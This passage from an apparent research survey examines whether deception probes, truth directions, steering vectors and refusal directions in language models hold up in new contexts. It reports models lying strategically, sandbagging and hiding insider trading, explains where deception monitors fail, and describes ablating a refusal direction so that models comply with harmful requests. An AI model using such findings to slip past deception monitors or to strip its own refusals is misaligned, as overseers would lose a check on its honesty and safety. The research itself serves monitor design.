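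Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a classifier that used only shape could reach at most 75 percent accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80 percent of the images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of the test images. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, gave 17.1 percent accuracy on the test images. IRM gave 66.9 percent, not far below the 73.0 percent of a network given greyscale images.

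### The case against IRM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that this success depends on the number of environments. In the paper's model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others have a relation that varies. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor only when there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses the varying features can satisfy the invariance condition exactly and have a lower training error than the correct one.

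For example, suppose that deceptive texts tend to be role-plays in one context and long in another. Within each class, the role-play and length scores are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In the first context, the average role-play score is +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and length is unrelated to deception. In the second, length has those averages and role-play is unrelated to deception. The sum of the two scores then has an average of +1 or −1 and a variance of 2 in both contexts, so it predicts deception in the same way. But if deceptive texts in a third context tend to be short and not role-plays, the sum will be lower on average for deceptive texts than for honest ones.

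This is a problem for concept directions, because activations have thousands of dimensions and researchers usually have few contexts. If the features that vary with context span 50 dimensions, the theorem requires at least 51 contexts. Karlekar and colleagues, who apply penalties of this kind to concept directions, had two contexts for two of their concepts and eight for the third. But this requirement is for the worst case. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two or three environments to be enough in their experiments, although their theorem also required many more.

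The non-linear result is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the correct one on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no IRM penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor when the test environment is different enough. If the varying features then reverse their relation to the label, the predictor's accuracy can be close to zero. A low penalty on the training contexts therefore doesn't show that a flexible predictor is invariant in other contexts.

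Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, published its best-known experimental criticism, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. When they chose each method's settings using only data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy and IRM averaged 66.0. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point. IRM clearly beat ordinary training on the coloured digits, 70.2 percent to 58.5, only when they chose the settings using data from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't have for a truly new context.

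These benchmarks are an imperfect test of the theory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment probably changes how the images look but not how they relate to their labels. A method designed to discard unstable relations has less to gain on those datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that benchmarks designed around spurious correlations give conflicting results about which methods work, and that the results on two of them, Waterbirds and NICO++, are negatively correlated.

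Some later papers report better results with other methods. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) separates features that cause the label from those that the label causes. Its method was only competitive with others on average accuracy, but it beat all the baselines in the worst environment, which is closer to what invariance should improve. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods still only matched ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of realistic shifts, while its own causally motivated network improved on ordinary training for almost all the datasets. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) repeats the criticism that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance, and tries to fix this by extending the penalty to simulated environments. These papers give some reason to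 think that causal structure can help, but their methods still need environments that vary the right features. A direction found with an invariance penalty needs testing in new contexts as much as any other direction does.

### When the target is the model's output

Whether this theory applies to activations depends on what the researcher wants to predict from them. It fits if the target is the model's own tendency to refuse, because activations are causes of that tendency. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures such a concept by the probability the model gives to words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't", and calculates how a small change in an earlier activation would change that probability.

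It is also easier to check that nobody intervenes on the target in a language model than in biology. Changing the context from customer service to fiction changes the activations, but the later layers still turn them into an output in the same way because the model's weights are the same. The assumption fails if a developer fine-tunes the model between contexts or filters its output in only one of them.

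Listing the causes is much harder. Later layers use information from earlier tokens, so the next-token probabilities generally depend on the activations of all the tokens so far. A researcher who records only the last token's activation leaves out causes, unless that activation comes from the final layer. Even a single activation with 8,192 entries has 2⁸¹⁹² subsets to test. Peters and colleagues suggest narrowing the list first with another method. Ten candidate directions, for example, would give 1,024 sets of scores to test. But the rest of the activation then becomes an unmeasured cause, and its correlation with the ten scores may change with context. The test could therefore reject every set and identify no causes, even if one of the ten directions has a large effect.

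Invariant causal prediction also assumes that a cause has the same influence everywhere, so it cannot measure how stable an effect is. In the invented example where steering along v raised refusals in customer service and lowered them in fiction, Woodward would count the score on v as a cause in both contexts. But if the score's effect also reverses between the contexts when nobody is steering, no set of predictors that contains the score will pass unless it also includes a variable for the fictional frame.

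Researchers who can edit activations need invariant causal prediction less than biologists do, because steering tests a cause directly. Natural differences between contexts still have one advantage as evidence, which is that they involve only activations the model produces, while steering can push activations far outside that range.

### When the target is a label

Most concept directions come from a different task, predicting a label from activations. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) introduced the distinction between causal learning, which predicts an effect from its causes, and anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) argues that predictions of effects from causes should be robust to changes in the inputs, and notes that many classifiers instead predict causes from effects. For example, a doctor who infers a disease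 from its symptoms relies on a relation that changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common.

It is not always obvious whether a classifier's inputs cause its labels or its labels cause the inputs. In the dialogue that ends the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, one character cites the causal learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the digit the writer had in mind caused the pixels. The other replies that people label the images after looking at them, so the images cause the labels. A similar disagreement could arise over deception probes, because the answer depends on who or what determines the label.

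| Source of the label | Relation to the activations | What one can expect to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to lie or a secret bit, set before the model runs | The label causes the activations | The distribution of activations given the label, if the contexts differ only in how common each label is |
| People who judge a text that the model reads | The text causes both | The distribution of the label given the activations, if these retain everything the judges use |
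| A judge who reads the model's reply | Activations during writing cause the label through the reply | The distribution of the label given all the relevant activations, if the judge and the model's weights stay the same |

In the first case, invariant causal prediction is of little use for finding a concept direction. Researchers often balance their data so that half the texts in every context are deceptive. The label then has the same distribution in every context, so the test accepts the empty set and the method returns nothing, however well some direction separates the two groups. This result is correct, because no activation causes the label, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a detector.

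Predicting a label from its effects has an advantage when labels are scarce, because unlabelled data may help. If the label causes the activations, their distribution may show a pattern, such as two clusters. If the activations cause the label, their distribution should contain no information about how they determine it. Researchers therefore predicted that unlabelled data would help only with anticausal tasks, where the label causes the inputs. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a review of published benchmarks supported this prediction, and that researchers later found similar results in language processing.

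### A stable direction with an unstable probability

Suppose that a direction gives honest texts scores with a normal distribution of mean −1 and variance 1, and deceptive texts scores with mean +1 and the same variance. Let p be the base rate, the share of texts that are deceptive. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text with score h is deceptive are

2h + log(p / (1 − p)).

The slope of 2 comes from the formula 2μ/σ² in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, with μ and σ² both equal to 1. The second term is zero when p is 0.5 and log(1/9), or about −2.2, when p is 0.1. This change in p shifts the intercept, but the direction and slope stay the same. The AUROC also stays at about 0.92, because it does not depend on the base rate.

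The probability of deception at a given score changes with the base rate. For a text with a score of 1, it is 88 percent at the first base rate and 45 percent at the second. Invariant causal prediction would reject this score as a predictor because the distribution of the label given the score differs between the two contexts. A direction can therefore fail the method's test and still be a stable readout.

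Used as an alarm with a threshold of 0, the direction catches 84 percent of deceptive texts and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of honest ones, whatever the base rate. But when the share of deceptive texts falls from 50 to 10 percent, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 84 to 37 percent. This is label shift, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines as a change in how common the labels are while the distribution of the features within each class stays fixed. Correcting for it requires no new labels. If p is the share of deceptive texts, the average score over all texts is 2p − 1, so an average of −0.8 in the new context implies that p is 0.1, and subtracting 2.2 from the log-odds corrects the probabilities.

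This correction fails if the new context also changes the scores within a class. Suppose that half the texts are still deceptive, but honest texts now have an average score of −0.5 instead of −1. The same threshold raises a false alarm on 31 percent of honest texts, nearly twice as many as before. The average score of all texts is now 0.25, so the formula would wrongly estimate that 62.5 percent of them are deceptive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises this problem for detectors that read a model's activations to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. Developers usually set the threshold on a curated collection of harmless prompts, and the false-alarm rate can be very different on the harmless prompts that real users write.

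## Do deception and truth probes keep working in new contexts?

A probe can rely on the wrong feature when that feature coincides with the concept in the training data, and the error shows only in a context that separates the two. Adding the word "not" to statements was enough to expose this error in truth probes.

### The negation problem

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a detector that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell proposed. The detector is a small neural network that uses the activations of a late layer to estimate whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's LLaMA 30B and true and false statements about seven subjects, such as animals, cities and companies. When they trained probes on six subjects and tested them on the seventh, scientific facts, the probes classified 81 to 83 percent of the statements correctly,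 depending on the layer.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. In a second experiment, they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53 to 60 percent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in ordinary sentences.

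The second result may be partly due to how few negations they added, since the 550 made up only about 3 percent of more than 16,000 training statements. In the two-coordinate example, difference in means applied to such an uneven mixture yields a direction of about (1, 0.93), which is almost as sensitive to the wrong feature as to the right one. The formula applies only roughly here because their probe was not linear.

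Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. A direction g separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. A second direction q also separates them, but its sign reverses under negation. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

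t·g + t·p·q.

The difference in means computed from affirmative statements alone points along g + q, where g separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and q reverses under negation. If g and q are at right angles, true negated statements score 2(|g|² − |q|²) higher on g + q than false negated ones. This difference is negative when q is longer than g, so false negated statements then score higher than true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 percent accuracy.

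Which of the two directions dominates seems to depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data ranked both kinds correctly. We would expect this if q is longer than g in the early layers and shorter in the middle ones.

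Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to weak models instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes passed on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They inferred that only the more capable models represent truth consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass and probed only one layer of each model. A weaker model could also contain g but fail this test because its q is longer, and training probes only on affirmative statements cannot rule that out.

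### From false statements to lies

A truth probe estimates whether a statement is false, while a deception monitor must detect whether a model is trying to mislead someone. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceives strategically without being told to, for example by hiding insider trading. The probes did well, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 according to Jayabahu.

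Later tests covered more kinds of lie. Liars' Bench, a benchmark from Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all generated by the four open models under study. It counts a response as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and it defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. The benchmark's Mean Probe is trained on pairs in which a model produces the same statement twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive.

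*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compares this probe with two alternatives on Llama 3.3 70B. One is built the same way, but at layer 40 instead of layer 20. The other is a persona direction, found by having the model play deceptive and honest characters.

| Liars' Bench dataset | Mean Probe, layer 20 | Same recipe, layer 40 | Persona direction, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
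| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.972 | 0.912 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 | 0.980 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.712 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.936 | 0.912 |

The Mean Probe does very well on three datasets, but on the other two it usually ranks honest and deceptive responses in the wrong order. It does worst on the knowledge reports, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question after showing that it knows it. Moving the probe to layer 40 raises its AUROC on that dataset from 0.12 to 0.936 but lowers it on insider trading from 0.93 to 0.338, so a layer chosen using one of these datasets would work badly on the other. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar dependence on depth, with logistic regression scoring 0.64 on harm-pressure choice at one depth and 0.31 at another.

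A probe that ranks most lies above honest answers can also fail to flag them. Liars' Bench sets the threshold so that a probe flags 1 percent of ordinary answers. On the knowledge reports, the layer-40 probe with an AUROC of 0.936 scored most of the lies above the honest reports, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at that threshold.

Ying and colleagues similarly found that their linear probes worked across most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

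Lie detectors made by fine-tuning whole models can also work poorly in new contexts. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer whether they had lied. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped the detector catch another kind, deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did.

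The evidence on whether more varied training data helps is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve transfer. But when Al Zami and colleagues trained linear probes on a single dataset, the AUROC on the others averaged 0.732, and training on every dataset except the one being tested raised the average to 0.850. Variety probably helps only if it breaks the correlations that would mislead the detector.

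### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Developers worry mostly about lies a model tells without being instructed to, but researchers can produce instructed lies in any quantity. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed version, the system prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, it gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another language model classified the replies as honest or deceptive.

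| Training data | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes transferred almost perfectly from spontaneous to instructed deception, but less well from instructed to spontaneous, which matters more to a developer. The figure of 0.918 is also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of the combinations Luikham tried. The probe was trained at the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the reply, and someone without labelled examples of spontaneous deception would not know to choose that combination.

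The gap was much larger on a harder task, in which Luikham trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed deception correctly classified more than 99 percent of honest replies, but only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified all the instructed fabrications and 92 percent of the instructed omissions.

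Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects more obvious ones. Another possible explanation is how the data are labeled. In the instructed data, the prompt determines the label, so a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous data, a judge labels the reply after reading it, so the probe has less opportunity to rely on the set-up.

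Probes can also do worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to lie, after confirming from the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Both probes did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning still averaged 82 percent accuracy over lies and honest answers, though the check had favoured models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

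### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The persona direction in *The Geometry of Lies* is computed without labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues had each model answer questions as one of 12 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, or one of 13 honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and took the difference in means between the two groups. On Llama, the direction averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. It also outperformed these probes on models from Mistral and Google, but on Alibaba's Qwen it scored 0.453 and the probes scored 0.559.

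A simpler cue, whether the reply denies knowledge, explains part of the success on Llama. Of the 139 lies in the knowledge reports, 125 deny knowledge, which honest answers rarely do. A rule that checks only for such denials, without using any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset, compared with 0.912 for the persona direction.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The persona direction's AUROC fell to 0.721, which is within the range of the middle 95 percent of 1,000 random directions, whose upper end was 0.733. An AUROC of 0.5 would have been too low a baseline here. Random directions can score well above it, presumably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions and almost any direction picks up some of the difference.

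They also built a knowledge direction for this case, using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It is again a difference in means. Since the denials were identical, the direction could not come from the wording of the reply. On Llama's identically worded denials, it scored 0.793, above the random directions' 0.733. It also scored above the random range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Google's Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies.

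This is some evidence that the direction tracks whether the model can answer the question. But questions nobody can answer may differ from questions that others can answer and the model cannot, and the model's honest denials concern the second kind. Neither direction can reliably detect lies yet. With thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

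### The information is there, but the probe misses it

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated whether a failed probe had lacked the necessary information or had used it badly. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B had an opportunity to lie, then tested them on three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the first, the model plays a trader who must report whether it used insider information. In the second, someone asks the trader to confirm that it did not use insider information. The third contains sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task.

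The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and trained a new probe on each target dataset. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the 100 components contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies on all three datasets.

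That result alone does not show that the original probe missed deception. A probe trained on a target dataset can learn its spurious correlations. For example, a probe trained on the knowledge reports can learn to recognise denials. Yoo and Skapars' second experiment gives stronger evidence because they used the target data only to choose which components the probe could use, and fitted its weights only on role-play. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the target. About 13 to 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

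This works only if the chosen components predict deception in the same direction in role-play and in the target. A feature specific to the target would not help, because the role-play data would give it no useful weight. The components could still represent something else that accompanies deception in both datasets, such as denying an accusation. A developer without labelled examples from the target cannot use the method, so its scores are an upper limit on what choosing better features could achieve.

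Yoo and Skapars therefore tried choosing the components without target data. They showed a language model the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. The model gave a low rating to a component that contrasted medical leave with project updates, and a higher rating to one that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Using only the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC on the reports from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than the original, so the probe had relied most on features that did not transfer.

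### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe may also fail because its training labels fit two concepts equally well. In Jayabahu's game, a model tells allies a secret bit and tells rivals the opposite bit. The labels "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical on every ally trial, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so collecting more ally trials cannot separate the two concepts.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the other bit, so the positive cases for one label are the negative cases for the other. Ignoring ties,

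AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

The ally-trained probe that scored 0.006 for truth in the reward-trained Gemma model therefore scored an almost perfect 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which is what the task requires the model to say. The training data give no reason to call it a truth probe rather than a probe for the prescribed answer.

Aliasing does not always make a probe fail. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Probes fitted on both kinds of speaker scored 1.000 in all these models. In four reward-trained models, the new direction had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally-trained one, so it was not just that direction with its sign reversed.

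The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes could detect a stated bit by layer 4 in Gemma, but when the model had to work out the bit, a probe fitted on both speakers stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This delay suggests that the later layers contain a computed answer. Probes fitted on two of the four question templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two, though all four required the same kind of comparison.

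Many deception probes face a milder form of the same ambiguity, because researchers label the data by instruction. Suppose they use honest and deceptive instructions equally often, and the model lies on a share d₁ of trials under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one. The label "the instruction was deceptive" then agrees with "the model lied" on a share

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of the trials. If d₁ is 0.02 and d₂ is 0.98, the two labels agree 98 percent of the time. Jayabahu tested this by inserting ready-made replies that did not state the bit at all, so that no reply was a lie. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received. A high AUROC on instructed deception is therefore compatible with a probe that detects only the instruction.

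### A perfect score on an easy test

A probe can also transfer well because the contexts share a cue other than deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained linear probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested each probe on the other two. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, though each subject had only 12 facts. Every lie followed a role-play template that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A search for the word "fiction" in the prompts would presumably have scored as well in every subject. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

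Nyoma then varied the template by adding a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These experiments also represented activations differently, by their cosine similarities to 48 neutral prompts, so the fall from 1.000 to 0.873 does not measure the effect of the template alone. The 0.873 is still better evidence of a deception signal than the 1.000, because the probes tested across formats could not succeed merely by recognising one template.

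Prompt length was another possible shortcut. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until they were as long as the lying ones. Transfer between Qwen and a third model, SmolLM2, still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so it isn't clear whether the padding removed a shortcut or disrupted the activations.

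The value of a transfer test depends on which rival explanations the change of context can rule out, and the number of new topics or datasets is a poor guide to that.

| Transfer test | What a success would rule out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From one subject to another (Nyoma) | The probe reads the vocabulary of one subject | 1.000 |
| From role-play to bluffing or back, within a model family (Nyoma) | The probe reads one template | 0.873 |
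| From instructed to spontaneous deception (Luikham) | The probe reads only the instruction to deceive | 0.918 |
| From allies to rivals, in the reward-trained Gemma (Jayabahu) | The probe reads the prescribed answer | 0.006 |
| Identically worded denials, persona direction on Llama (Al Zami and colleagues) | The direction reads the wording of the reply | 0.721, with random directions reaching 0.733 |

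### What a failed transfer shows about the model

A failed transfer shows that a probe at a given layer is not a reliable detector in the new context. It is much weaker evidence about what the model represents. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated sentences, but Bürger and colleagues later found a direction that worked for both negated and affirmative sentences. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe failed on activations from which another probe read the bit perfectly.

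An AUROC well below 0.5 is evidence that relevant information is present, because reversing the scores would give a good ranking. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The model may lack the information, or the probe may rely on features that are irrelevant in the new context, as in Yoo and Skapars' sandbagging test. Training a new probe on the new context helps distinguish these cases. If that probe also fails, the information may still be available at another layer or in a form that no linear probe can read. In Jayabahu's comparison task, someone who looked only at the first 16 layers would have concluded that the model never computed the bit.

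Sometimes a probe seems to fail in a new context because the labels there are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues used another language model to check their candidate lies against fuller information, and about a quarter of the labels changed. They also suggest that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role. If so, its false statements in that role are not lies by the benchmark's definition, and a probe may be right not to flag them.

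A truth probe can also classify a statement's truth correctly and still miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. When a truth probe scores such a statement as true, it misses the deception because the developer is using it to detect a different concept, not because it failed to transfer.

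The evidence that a probe has failed is strongest when we have independent evidence of what the model believes. Cooney's models, which were trained to lie, come closest to this case. Their written reasoning showed beliefs that contradicted their answers, yet the probes did much worse on them. Jayabahu's remedy is to fit a probe on both truthful and deceptive contexts, but this requires labelled examples of the deception the probe is meant to catch. A developer monitoring a model may not have such examples if nobody has caught the model lying yet.

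## Do steering vectors and refusal directions have the same effect in every context?

A steering vector can make a behaviour more likely on average and still make it less likely on many individual prompts. In the invented example with three contexts, the vector increased refusals in customer service and reduced them in fiction. Researchers have found such reversals in real models, even among questions from a single dataset.

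### Reversed effects within one dataset

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely from one prompt to the next. For about a third of prompts, steering made the desired answer less likely. Steering hardly changed some behaviours, and vectors often worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to compute them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and the same 36 datasets of two-choice questions. Each dataset concerns one behaviour or attitude, and one answer to each question displays it. They computed a difference in means from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured the gap between the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores the model gives tokens before converting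 them into probabilities. Steering has a reversed effect on a question if it moves this gap towards the answer it was meant to make less likely.

They also computed each vector from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five examples came first. All seven types gave vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly the best. The vectors again pushed about a third of answers the wrong way, from 3 to 50 percent depending on the dataset. This count includes very small shifts, so steering may not have changed the model's choice in every case.

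Vectors computed from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The estimate was therefore unstable, although the vectors had similar effects on average. This comparison varied only the prompts used to compute the vectors, and the test questions always had the same format.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One is directional agreement. Each question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences pointed in roughly the same direction as their average. To see why this might matter, suppose three questions give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their average, (1, 0), points the opposite way from the third difference. If the answer to each question depends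 on the activation's score along that question's own difference, steering with the average helps on the first two questions and has the opposite of the intended effect on the third.

The other property is how well the vector separates the two sets of activations. In a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures separation by

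d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average scores for the two kinds of answer and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. For normal distributions with equal variances, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

A shortage of training data does not explain the reversals. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one computed from 500. Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple an intervention for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. Some datasets may instead mix several behaviours under one name, which would also produce differences that point in different directions. Both studies used one model and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often steering reverses a behaviour in longer text.

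### The best detectors are often poor steering vectors

Braun's results suggest that a behaviour is easier to steer if difference in means separates it well. But the method that detects a concept best may not steer it best. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They trained each method on 144 examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

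For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each method and concept using half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

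| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means and linear probes detected the concepts equally well, but difference in means scored more than twice as high on steering. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results for truth. The last two rows compare ways of choosing features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

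In *AxBench*, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering vectors. The detection test may also have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 without using activations. Wu and colleagues averaged each concept's steering scores over five test instructions, so the results show whether a vector works on average but give little evidence about whether its effect is stable.

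### The case for a single refusal direction

The refusal direction is the best-studied direction with a large effect. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues, covers 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction largely stopped refusals and adding it produced them, so the researchers argue that it is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

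These experiments are strong evidence that the direction has a causal effect, but they do not show that it is the only one that would work. The researchers selected it from many candidates because it had the desired effects on a validation set. They describe their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model refuse and then generate a plausible justification.

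The effect also varied with the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 percent of a set of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9 percent without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2 and 74.8 percent. The Llama prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone did not seem to explain the difference. In Llama 2, at least, refusal depended on more than this direction.

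### Refusal in other languages

If a refusal direction represents something independent of language, a direction found in one language should affect refusals in others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested this first with directions from English and then with directions from German, Chinese and Thai, three languages in which the models had effective safety training. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to around 90 percent or more in every language tested.

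The 2026 paper repeated the experiment with English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction again worked in all four languages, and so did the Belarusian one, with compliance between 0.90 and 0.97. But ablating the Bashkir direction gave a compliance rate of only 0.06 on English requests and 0.44 on Belarusian ones. Ablating the Tajik direction gave rates of 0.33 and 0.72.

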